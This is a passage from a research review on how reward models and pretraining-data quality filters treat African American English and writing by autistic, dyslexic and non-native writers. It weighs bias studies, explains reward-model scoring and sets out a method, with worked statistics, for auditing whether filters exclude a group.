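The training signals from two unrelated problems in mainstream English had an average similarity of 0.57, while those from the mainstream and AAE versions of the same problem averaged only 0.35. Changing the dialect therefore altered the training signal more than changing the problem did. Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated mainstream text.

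The controls weaken the case that the result is specific to dialect. Deleting 15 percent of the characters in a mainstream problem gave a similarity of 0.36, and capitalising letters at random gave 0.34, even though every word stayed readable. Gradients are evidently very sensitive to any kind of change in the surface of a text. The unrelated mainstream problems also came from the same benchmark and shared its formal style, which probably made their gradients more alike.

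A different gradient could mean that the AAE version is harder to learn from, or that the model can learn something from it that it can't learn from the mainstream version, such as the grammar of AAE. The second reading would support keeping dialect text in the corpus. Yang trained no models, so we can't tell from the experiment which reading is right.

### Mainstream continuations of AAE text

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests whether models still predict AAE less well than mainstream English when the preceding text is in AAE. It splits each pair of tweets into a beginning and an ending and tries all four combinations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, the ending could be "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". All six chatbots tested gave the mainstream ending a lower perplexity, even when the beginning was in AAE.

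Part of this preference may arise because Gemini wrote the mainstream endings, and machine-written text tends to be predictable. The researchers also had Gemini translate the mainstream tweets back into AAE, so they could control for this by comparing two machine-written endings.

The results were less uniform when the researchers had the models choose an ending. After an AAE beginning, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the mainstream ending 59.9 percent of the time, but Google's Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4 percent of the time. Gemma 3's result didn't hold on a separate set of tweets, where it chose the AAE ending only 42.9 percent of the time.

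The preference for mainstream endings was strongest in tweets with clause-level features, especially multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody". It was weaker, but still present, in tweets with the habitual "be". Two AAE writers could therefore get quite different scores depending on which features they use.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual way to train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the difference between the scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

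P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score for answer A to that prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the scores appears in the formula. Suppose the model adds some number c(x), which may be different for every prompt, to the scores of all answers to that prompt:

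(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The added number cancels, so the human choices give no information about it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two sets of scores equivalent if they differ only by such a number. They show that equivalent scores lead to the same ideal chatbot in the standard form of reinforcement learning.

Some invented scores show why this matters for dialect:

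| Question | Good answer | Bad answer | Difference | Predicted preference for the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In mainstream English | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| In AAE, both answers score lower | 2 | −1 | 3 | 95% |
| In AAE, only the good answer scores lower | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

The good answer scores 2 points lower in both AAE rows. In the middle row this is harmless, because the reward model still prefers the good answer as strongly as before. In the bottom row the chatbot would get a weaker signal on how to answer AAE speakers. A researcher who looked only at the good answer's score couldn't tell the two cases apart.

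Comparing scores across prompts can still be informative. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably won't change which answers are helpful, so the scores might stay comparable. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for training on comparisons between answers to different prompts. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee comparable scores, and *WildReward* (2026) reports that conventional reward models compare answers poorly across prompts.

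The added number does matter if a developer uses a reward model as a filter. *Poolwise* (2026) studies this kind of filtering, which uses reward scores to select the best responses from a pool covering many prompts. If all answers to AAE prompts scored 2 points lower, a single cutoff would remove more conversations with AAE speakers, even if the model ranked the answers within each conversation correctly.

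### AAE in the answer

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They removed items that contained computer code, which left 1,843. They then used VALUE and PhonATe to translate the prompts and answers into AAE.

The 17 reward models picked the better answer 70 to 89 percent of the time on the mainstream originals, and all of them did worse on the AAE versions. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

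The translations may have caused some of these errors. In one example, the task was to divide 45 by 9, and the translation programs turned the better answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." They left the worse answer, "22.5", unchanged, and the reward model preferred it. In four of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues print, the preferred answer was a number or a brief refusal that the translation had barely changed. A model that lowers the score slightly for every odd spelling will penalise a long, helpful answer more than a short, useless one. It could make these mistakes even if it understood AAE well.

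Reward models are also fragile in general. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small input changes that should not affect the ranking can substantially reduce their accuracy, sometimes to below chance. These changes include random typing errors, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). To show that the 4-point drop is a penalty for dialect, a study would have to misspell the mainstream answers to the same degree and find a smaller drop.

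Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the mainstream and AAE versions. On the machine-translated answers, all 17 models gave the mainstream versions higher scores on average, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. If d here is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the mainstream version scored higher in about 67 to 85 percent of pairs.

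The results were very different on 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them the tweets from Groenwold and colleagues. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAE, and ten of the 17 were smaller than 0.2 in either direction.

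The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the reward models penalized the translation programs' spelling more than they penalized AAE. A dialect classifier gave the translated answers a 10 percent probability of being AAE, up from 6 percent before translation, and gave the human-written AAE texts 39 percent. So the consistent penalty fell on the texts that looked less like AAE. The classifier is unreliable, as native speakers' checks of its labels in C4 showed, but the difference is large. This pattern also conflicts with the view in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* that artificial AAE understates the effects of the real dialect.

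The test on human-written pairs is weaker because they came without prompts. Mire and colleagues entered an empty prompt, which reward models rarely or never see in training, so a tweet in either dialect was an unusual input. The training method may also matter. The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from models trained directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Such a model scores a text by comparing the probability it gives the text with the probability given by an earlier version of itself. If both versions found AAE hard to predict, much of that difficulty would cancel out in the score.

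These tweets also show that predictability alone does not determine reward. Yang's language models had almost three times as much perplexity on AAE tweets from the same collection as on the mainstream versions, yet the reward models did not consistently score either version higher. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found something similar when language models judged answers in different languages. Most favoured English, but perplexity could explain only part of this preference.

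### Answering AAE in mainstream English

In another test, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. The formula makes the two scores comparable because any amount the model adds for the prompt is the same for both answers. All 17 models preferred the mainstream answer, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 (average 0.57) when the prompt was in AAE and from 0.39 to 0.96 (average 0.62) when it was in mainstream English, so the user's dialect made almost no difference to this preference.

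A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer everyone in mainstream English. But the AAE answers were again machine translations, and a person might also reject an answer that spelled "the" as "deh". Mire and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is the public preference datasets used to train these models, which contain very little text that looks like AAE.

Whether this preference is a fault depends partly on what AAE speakers want. Many of the Black Americans surveyed by Sandoval and colleagues wanted mainstream English in formal settings. In *DialectLLM* (2026), speakers of six other varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English, chose a reply written for an assistant over one written to sound like a user in 81 percent of comparisons. A reward model's preference for mainstream answers could thus match many dialect speakers' views on how a chatbot should write, but it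 is harder to defend ranking a better answer below a worse one because the better one is in AAE.

### AAE in the question

Yang tested ten newer reward models from three developers. Each model scored the same correct answer to a ReDial problem twice, once after the mainstream version of the problem and once after the AAE version.

Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores for the two dialects. Five scored the correct answer higher after the mainstream question and three after the AAE question. The direction depended on the type of problem too. Across all the models, the correct answer scored 0.43 points higher after a mainstream question about algorithms, but 0.14 points lower after one about planning. The gaps were small for every type of problem (d of 0.25 or less). The direction also differed between two reward models of the same size from the Allen Institute for AI.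 The one built on the base version of Llama gave scores 0.41 points higher after mainstream questions, and the one built on the chatbot version gave scores 0.19 points higher after AAE questions.

Yang calls these preferences incoherent, but the formula allows a less worrying explanation. Changing the dialect of the question changes the prompt, and a reward model can add a different number to the scores for each prompt. Yang scored only correct answers, so the results can't show whether a gap of 0.43 points is a real penalty for AAE speakers or a harmless shift that applies to bad answers too.

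Small averages can also hide real biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models for social stereotypes and found averages near zero that came from opposite biases cancelling out. The model that scored as most biased also varied between tests of the same bias.

Yang also tested single words and word pieces that occurred in only one of the two dialects. The reward models scored each as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless" (d = 0.27).

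All the words answered the same prompt, so the formula allows their scores to be compared. But the words differ in meaning, so the comparison lacks the main advantage of a paired design. "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any dialect. The result shows that dialect words don't automatically lower a reward score, but it can't show that reward models score AAE higher because it is AAE.

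The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Mire and colleagues found a consistent penalty for answers in machine-made AAE, while Yang found no consistent penalty for questions in AAE that people had written. The results could differ because the dialect was in the answers in one study and the questions in the other, or because of how the AAE was produced. The studies also tested different reward models. The penalty for AAE answers is the better-supported finding, because Mire and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, but no one has yet shown that it applies to AAE as people write it.

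### What a decisive test would need

AAE speakers would have to write the material, including questions they might ask a chatbot and answers they would find natural. Mire and colleagues call for question-and-answer pairs of this kind. Each question would need a good and a bad answer, and each text would need a mainstream English version with the same meaning and about the same length.

A reward model would then score every combination of question and answer, and the researchers would compare only scores for the same question. This would separate two problems that the existing studies mix together. If the model scored a mainstream answer above an equally good AAE answer, it would be penalising dialect in the chatbot's writing. It would be misinterpreting the user's dialect if it distinguished good mainstream answers from bad ones less accurately when the question was in AAE. Yang's problems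 are multiple-choice, so the wrong options could serve as bad answers for the second test.

The test would also need two controls. Mainstream answers with random misspellings would show how much unfamiliar spelling alone lowers scores, and paraphrased mainstream answers would show how much any rewriting changes them. Style strongly affects scores even within mainstream English. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the more structured of two answers 89.5 percent of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models favour the phrasing of familiar language models, and warns that a simple correction can't remove this bias because style and content are entangled.

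Finally, AAE speakers should choose between the same answers, because the existing accuracy test relies on the assumption that people's preferences stay the same after translation, and nobody asked AAE speakers whether they do.

### Other groups of writers

No published study seems to have tested reward models on paired texts by non-native, autistic, dyslexic or Deaf writers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) includes autistic people and Deaf people as groups that a model may be biased for or against, but not as writers.

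The closest evidence on second-language writing comes from *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026). Six language models and a group of native speakers rated Japanese texts without being told who had written them. Both rated the non-native writing lower, with the largest gap in fluency and the smallest in solidarity, or how warm or likeable the writer seemed. The lower fluency ratings may be accurate, but a learner's grammar is not evidence of how competent or friendly they are. The study used general language models as judges rather than reward models, but a reward model trained on people's choices could learn the same attitudes, since the native speakers shared them.

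Researchers could also test reward models on non-native writing with pairs from the edited manuscripts that Park and colleagues used. For dyslexic writers, they could ask volunteers for drafts from before and after a spellcheck. In both cases, they would not need a program to imitate how a group writes.

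## What a model loses without this writing

A model trained on little of a group's writing could fail that group in four ways. It could misinterpret what members mean, treat them less safely and fairly than other users, describe their lives mainly from outsiders' accounts, or accept only one way of writing as good. Researchers have found signs of all four problems in finished models, mostly by testing African American English (AAE). There is much less evidence on whether filtering causes them.

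### Understanding what users mean

A model that misreads a dialect can miss something as basic as whether the writer is pleased or annoyed. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six open models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, both in the original AAE and in a mainstream translation. A poor translation could change the label by itself, so the researchers counted only tweets that got the same label in the original and in a version translated back into AAE. Gemma 3 still labelled the mainstream version differently for 13 percent of these tweets, and Llama 3.1 did so for 48 percent.

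The figure for Llama probably overstates the effect of dialect. Llama often gave different labels to the two AAE versions of a tweet, so its labels were unstable in general. The test also counts label changes rather than mistakes, and some of the wrong labels may have been on the mainstream versions.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that tests on old tweets reveal little about how well a chatbot helps people complete tasks. Their framework generates questions a customer might ask, converts them into several dialects with a program that applies documented grammar rules, and checks whether the answers are equally useful. Outsiders can run it because they only need to be able to send the chatbot messages.

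Harvey and colleagues used the framework to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap. A dialect speaker who is also dyslexic might therefore get especially poor answers, although the researchers did not test dyslexic people's errors. They also generated the dialect questions with a program instead of collecting them from speakers. Rufus uses other components besides its language model, such as product information, so the training text may not be the cause.

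No published study seems to have measured how often chatbots misread messages from autistic, dyslexic or Deaf users.

### Safe and fair treatment

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment comes from an experiment Hofmann and colleagues published in 2024. They adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners rate voices that speak in different dialects. They gave models paired tweets in AAE and mainstream English and measured which words the models associated with the writers. As Harvey and colleagues summarize the results, models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked AAE with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality. The same models gave more favourable descriptions when the prompt named African Americans openly. Researchers call this covert prejudice because the dialect triggers it without any mention of race.

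Later models show the same tendency. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. All three models rated the AAE versions worse on nearly every trait. The gap was largest for traits such as articulation (d of 0.59 to 0.69) and negligible for determination.

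The gaps mostly grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3 they grew by an average of 52 percent, but for other versions of Llama they did not grow consistently. So an employer who asked a model to rank applicants against each other could get a more biased result than one who asked for separate scores.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models with 260 pairs from the same collection of tweets. They added versions in Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, which a language model wrote and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked. They then measured the probability each model gave to words such as "reliable" or "shady" as descriptions of the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with mainstream English, negative words were on average about 17 percent more likely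 after AAE, 13 percent more likely after Pidgin and 15 percent less likely after Nigerian Standard English. A variety can therefore differ from the American standard without leading models to judge the writer more negatively.

These effects are small, only modestly larger than the differences Abdullah and Orji got from a trivial change, such as describing a person who likes red instead of one who likes blue. Some opposite descriptions of a roommate also became more likely together, "dirty" and "clean" after AAE and "loud" and "quiet" after Pidgin. A simple stereotype would raise the probability of one word and lower that of the other, so part of the measured effect may be a general disturbance in the model's predictions.

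The tweets used in all three studies are a further problem. Harvey and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers who wrote the mainstream versions were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and that they also removed swear words they were supposed to keep. In more than 10 percent of cases, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than its translation. In one pair, the main changes were from "ppl" to "people" and from "that's" to "that is", neither of which has much to do with AAE. A model that rates the original as ruder or less articulate may be reacting to swearing or texting style. The direction of the bias is consistent across many models, but nobody knows how much of it comes from the dialect.

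*Dialect vs Demographics*, by Irti Haq and Belén Saldías, tests whether models also apply their safety training differently. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL completed 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man, in mainstream English. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or mainstream English. The models refused the dialect prompts less often and gave slightly more negative answers to them, so Haq and Saldías conclude that writing in dialect weakens a model's safeguards.

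Their detailed results are only weak evidence that models behave less safely with dialect speakers. Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 sentences, but only 38 of these failures were refusals on policy grounds. Most of the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 times when it was in mainstream English with no stated identity. The increase therefore came mainly from the stated identity, and AAE did not reduce evasions compared with mainstream English. AAE prompts also raised the negativity of answers by only about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves.

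Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and many are far smaller than the strongest current ones, so the gaps may be a different size in newer or larger models.

### Knowledge at first hand

A corpus can contain a lot of text about autistic people by parents, clinicians and journalists, but little by autistic people themselves. A filter for educational value would presumably be more likely to keep a clinic's web page than a forum thread in which autistic adults complain about clinics, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

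Finished models seem to portray autism largely from an outsider's perspective. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) reports that models writing as an autistic person tend to use stereotypes of deficit. Autistic people's own discussions include frustration, dark humour and direct criticism of institutions. The paper attributes this to training on human preferences, which it argues builds the majority's norms into the model.

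The most detailed test concerns advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. They based the questions on 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or obsessive. To check that a question tested a stereotype, they had the user claim the trait in some prompts and its opposite in others. They then compared answers to users who said they were autistic with answers to users who did not.

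Four stereotypes affected most models' advice. When users said they were autistic, the models more often told them to avoid social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. Of eleven autistic people interviewed about the results, some found such advice affirming, while others called it infantilizing or worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs.

Wohn and colleagues varied what users said about themselves, not how they wrote, so the results don't show how models treat autistic writing. But the results are relevant to users who disclose a diagnosis in the hope of better answers. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes neurodivergent users who find a chatbot's default answers too neurotypical and add their neurotype to its standing instructions. The answers they get after doing this may also suit them poorly.

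Missing first-hand writing is only one possible explanation for these stereotypes. Models could also learn them from the large amount of writing about autistic people by outsiders that filters keep. In that case, adding more text by autistic people would dilute the stereotypes but not remove them.

### More than one way of writing well

A model applies some standard of good writing whenever it edits a letter, grades an essay or rates a web page. In the ratings that Kondapally and colleagues collected, AAE tweets were marked down most on articulation, coherence and sophistication, which are judgments about form. Reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in machine-generated AAE.

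*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns that a chatbot favoring mainstream wording replaces users' own voices when it continues or edits their text. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

Losing this writing could also affect the next generation of models, because developers now use language models to rate pages for pretraining. Llama 3 produced the ratings behind FineWeb-Edu, and a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated tweets in African American English (AAE) as less articulate than their mainstream versions. If a model with this bias is told to reward clear writing, it may exclude good explanations in AAE from a corpus, leaving the next model with fewer examples that counter the bias. No one has traced this effect from one model to the next.

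The bias has proved hard to train away. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the mainstream version. This reduced the gap on only about half of the traits, and the gains were less consistent when the model saw both versions together.

### Whether filtering causes these failures

Tests of finished models can't separate the effects of filtering from those of other causes. African American English (AAE) is already scarce on the web, the text that survived filtering may express prejudice, and later training may introduce other preferences.

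Abdullah and Orji argue that scarce training text leads to prejudice. As evidence, they report that the varieties with higher perplexity were also associated with more negative words (r = 0.923). But with only four varieties, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation this strong about 8 percent of the time. Much of the correlation comes from Nigerian Standard English, which had both the lowest perplexity and the most favourable words. A language model wrote its sentences, which may be why other models predicted them easily.

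Another result suggests that six language models had learned more African American English (AAE) than they normally used, so missing text is at most part of the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared each model's internal activity on AAE and mainstream versions of the same text and computed the average difference. When this difference was added to the model's activity as it ran, with no further training, the models chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 18 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Three native speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE beginnings and found the adjusted model's version more natural in 63 percent of cases, against 11 percent for the original model's.

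In the closest thing to a direct experiment, Welbl and colleagues compared models trained with and without a toxicity filter. Filtering raised the loss more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary C4 text, where it did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

Much of the extra loss on AAE could come from swearing that the model no longer saw, rather than from grammar. AAE tweets score as toxic more often, and the strict filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on the most likely. C4's word list had also already removed a large share of AAE from the text that both models used, so the total effect of filtering on AAE could be larger than the measured one. This was a toxicity filter, so the result can't replace a test of a quality filter.

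*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested toxicity and quality filters, though it didn't break down the results by dialect. Toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognizing it. Quality filtering made them worse at recognizing toxic text and more likely to produce it. A quality filter can therefore affect a model's safety even though nobody designed it to.

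The clearest case of a filter that helps some people and harms others comes from models trained on images and captions. *FineVision* (2025) describes an experiment in which Pouget and colleagues restricted the training data to English captions. Scores on popular benchmarks centred on Western countries rose, but the model handled other cultures less well and performed worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have seen an improvement. However, the experiment removed whole languages, and removing dialects of English might have different effects.

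The choice of sources also matters. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models predict 546 kinds of text, including posts from 100 popular Reddit forums. Models trained only on Common Crawl had unusually large gaps in performance on many of these kinds of text. If a group writes mainly in places that a crawl covers badly, looser filters would bring back little of its writing.

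In published work, no one seems to have trained models with and without a quality filter and then tested them on AAE, learner English or writing by disabled people. For all four losses, the case against quality filters rests on correlation and on analogy with other filters.

### What filtering gains

Filtering lets developers get a better model for the same money. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, by Vinko Sabolčec and colleagues, notes that a model can match earlier results with as little as a tenth of the training text if that text comes from FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The team adapted the classifiers behind those two corpora to other languages and kept the top tenth of pages in each language. For each model size, the table compares training on text chosen by the better of their two classifiers with training on text that had passed only simpler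 filters. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns are from a test of regional knowledge.

| Model size | Average, simpler filters | Average, classifier | Regional knowledge, simpler filters | Regional knowledge, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 38.5 | 41.4 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| 3 billion | 44.0 | 45.3 | 30.1 | 30.4 |
| 8 billion | 52.9 | 53.4 | 38.0 | 38.6 |

The gains were smaller for the larger models, but size may not be the reason, because the two larger models had already trained on other text and used the filtered pages only in a final stage. Regional knowledge did not decline, which is evidence that an English standard of quality need not erase local content.

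The evidence on cultural knowledge is weaker. On a separate test of it, a model trained on text selected by the adapted classifier scored 61.6 and one trained on text selected by an existing multilingual filter scored 61.4, but Sabolčec and colleagues report no score for a model trained on the more loosely filtered text. Their results also can't show losses within a language, such as a loss of AAE.

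Filtering can help even when text is scarce. *Repetition over Diversity* found that German models trained several times on a small, strictly filtered collection consistently did better than models trained once on a larger, less strictly filtered one.

Whether filters have to exclude unusual writing depends partly on why they work. Nait Saada and colleagues found that training on pages selected by a classifier could give better benchmark results than training on the classifier's reference texts, so resemblance to those texts can't be the whole benefit. They argue that the classifier helps mainly by filtering out the worst of the web.

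The researchers also checked whether the scores measure quality in a stricter sense. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held for deliberately dirtied mixtures, but not for pages ranked by a classifier. A filter that removed spam and garbled pages but kept clear writing in unfamiliar styles might therefore preserve most of the benefit of filtering. Nobody has built such a filter and tested it on dialect.

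With enough computing power, training on noisy text does little harm to a model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually performed better when trained on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than on any of five filtered versions, even though the test text included educational pages of the kind that filters favour. Adding pages with their words in random order also helped the larger models. If a model can learn something from scrambled pages, coherent pages in a dialect are unlikely to harm it.

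This doesn't make filters obsolete. The sample had only 670 million tokens, and the researchers estimate that training on the full pool of 240 trillion would beat training on its filtered version only at around 10³⁰ calculations. By their formula (6 × parameters × tokens), training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, some 8,000 times fewer.

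Developers can loosen their filters without removing them, though. Documents labelled AAE make up about 0.12 percent of Dolma. Tripling their number would enlarge the corpus by roughly a quarter of one percent, so the extra computing power needed is no serious reason to leave them out.

### Objections to including more of this writing

Many people never agreed to have their posts used for training, and someone who writes in an autism forum may have said things meant only for other members. A style filter may exclude such posts, but it rejects and keeps pages without regard to what the writers wanted. Lack of consent is a stronger objection to collections that target a group. For example, the tweets behind most of the AAE experiments come from a collection whose terms allow only non-commercial academic use. Collecting writing from volunteers or paid contributors would avoid this problem, but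 these writers may not be typical of their group.

A model that knows a dialect better could also more easily identify and exclude its speakers. Abdullah and Orji recount an experiment in which one speaker phoned landlords in three dialects and, in mostly white areas, got far fewer appointments with AAE or Chicano English than with mainstream English. A model that screens applications could discriminate in the same way on a larger scale. Leaving AAE out of the training text offers little protection, since current models already respond differently to it. The risk may be greater for autistic writers, because a large collection of writing labelled by diagnosis could help a model reveal that they are autistic.

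Another worry is caricature. *Data Caricatures* showed that much of the AAE-labelled text in C4 came from advertisers, imitators and song lyrics, and more text of that kind could make a chatbot's AAE worse. But excluding the dialect has not prevented caricature either. In the comparison of continuations, native speakers flagged 35 percent of the ordinary models' versions as exaggerated, and 5 percent of the adjusted models'. Deas and colleagues propose that speakers help choose the text, which could reduce the risk.

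A survey by Sandoval and colleagues suggests that some AAE speakers prefer a chatbot that answers in mainstream English in formal settings. That preference isn't a good reason to leave AAE out of training, because users also need a chatbot to understand them. In pretraining, a language model learns to understand a dialect by predicting text written in it, which also teaches it to write the dialect. Developers can then use later training to choose which variety the chatbot writes, or let users choose.

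A dyslexic user benefits from a chatbot that recognizes "warnment" as "warning", even though users don't want the chatbot to write "warnment" itself.

Researchers can measure the two abilities separately too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that adjusting Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the share of tweets that got the same sentiment label in both dialects from 74 to 86 percent, and the share of AAE beginnings that the model completed in AAE from 39 to 58 percent. An AAE speaker who wants help with a job application would probably welcome the first change but have no use for the second.

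## How to measure whether a filter excludes a group

Calculating a retention ratio is simple. Most of the difficulty of an audit lies in finding suitable texts and knowing who wrote them.

### Setting up the comparison

An audit should test a narrowly defined group of writers, since opposite effects on dyslexic and autistic writers could cancel out if both were grouped as "neurodivergent". The comparison group should be as similar as possible in other respects. For tweets in African American English (AAE), Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing them with other people's tweets instead of formal rewrites, because the two sets would then be about equally informal.

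The auditor needs texts from before any filtering, since a sample from a finished corpus contains only the pages that passed. Stranisci and colleagues report that C4's word list flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men, but they calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged. The figures therefore don't show how often the list removes a sentence about a woman from ordinary web text.

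The source files should also be in similar condition. *DiaLLM* reports how much text a cleaning step kept from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English, a set of parallel national collections. The step kept 100 percent of the British and Nigerian text, 41.5 percent of the Indian text, and 38.0 percent of the Canadian text. *DiaLLM* attributes the variation to data quality and preprocessing needs, so these rates are weak evidence of how a filter treats Indian English.

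The auditor then runs the filter at the cutoff the developer uses. The retention ratio can change with the cutoff, so an old audit may no longer apply if the developer has changed it. In experiments for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the best setting was to keep the top three quality tiers at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest. If the developer repeats good pages during training, the auditor should count the copies too. Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to seven copies for Olmo 3, so two groups with equal retention rates could still end up with very unequal shares of the training text.

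### A worked example

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 pages from each group and sorts them into news and personal pages. All the numbers are invented.

| | News pages kept | Personal pages kept | All pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 700 of 4,000 (17.5%) | 300 of 6,000 (5%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |
| Group of interest | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 300 of 8,000 (3.75%) | 600 of 10,000 (6%) |

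The raw retention ratio is 6 / 10 = 0.60. Its uncertainty depends mainly on how many pages survive. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√((1 − p₁) / k₁ + (1 − p₂) / k₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two retention rates and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of pages kept. Here it is 0.05, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.66.

This formula treats every page as independent, but ten posts by one blogger are likely to pass or fail together. The auditor can allow for this with a bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio many times on random resamples of writers, keeping each writer's pages together. Stranisci and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap resamples of documents to measure how well filters agree.

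The group in the example writes more personal pages, which the filter rejects more often whoever wrote them. To remove this effect, the auditor asks what the filter would keep if the group had the comparison group's mix of 40 percent news and 60 percent personal pages:

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 3.75% = 8.25%

The adjusted ratio is 0.825, with an interval of 0.75 to 0.91. Topic therefore explains 2.25 points of the 4-point gap and leaves 1.75 unexplained. The ratio depends slightly on whose topic mix the auditor uses. If the auditor applied the group's mix of 20 and 80 percent to the comparison group, the comparison group's rate would fall to 7.5 percent and the ratio would be 0.80.

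The auditor also needs to control for length, either by comparing pages of similar length within each topic or by cutting all texts to one length, as Chambers and Kelley did with their Reddit posts. Cutting would hide how a minimum word count affects people who write very short messages, so it makes sense to run the filter on the full texts as well.

The remaining 1.75 points could come from style or from finer differences in subject, since "personal pages" covers both recipes and diaries. Comparing the filter's scores on two versions of the same page is a better test of style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* did this with Wikipedia-style rewrites, and an auditor could do it with dialect rewrites or with a writer's draft before and after a spellcheck.

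The two versions must mean the same thing. Yang checked this by comparing their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Similarity averaged 0.92 between AAE tweets and their mainstream rewrites, compared with 0.41 between unrelated texts. But some crowdworkers removed swear words from these tweets, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that only the dialect changed. Someone who speaks the dialect should also read a sample.

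### How many pages an audit needs

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

pages. The table applies this to a true retention ratio of 0.8.

| Comparison group's retention rate | Group's retention rate | Pages needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 390 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
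| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

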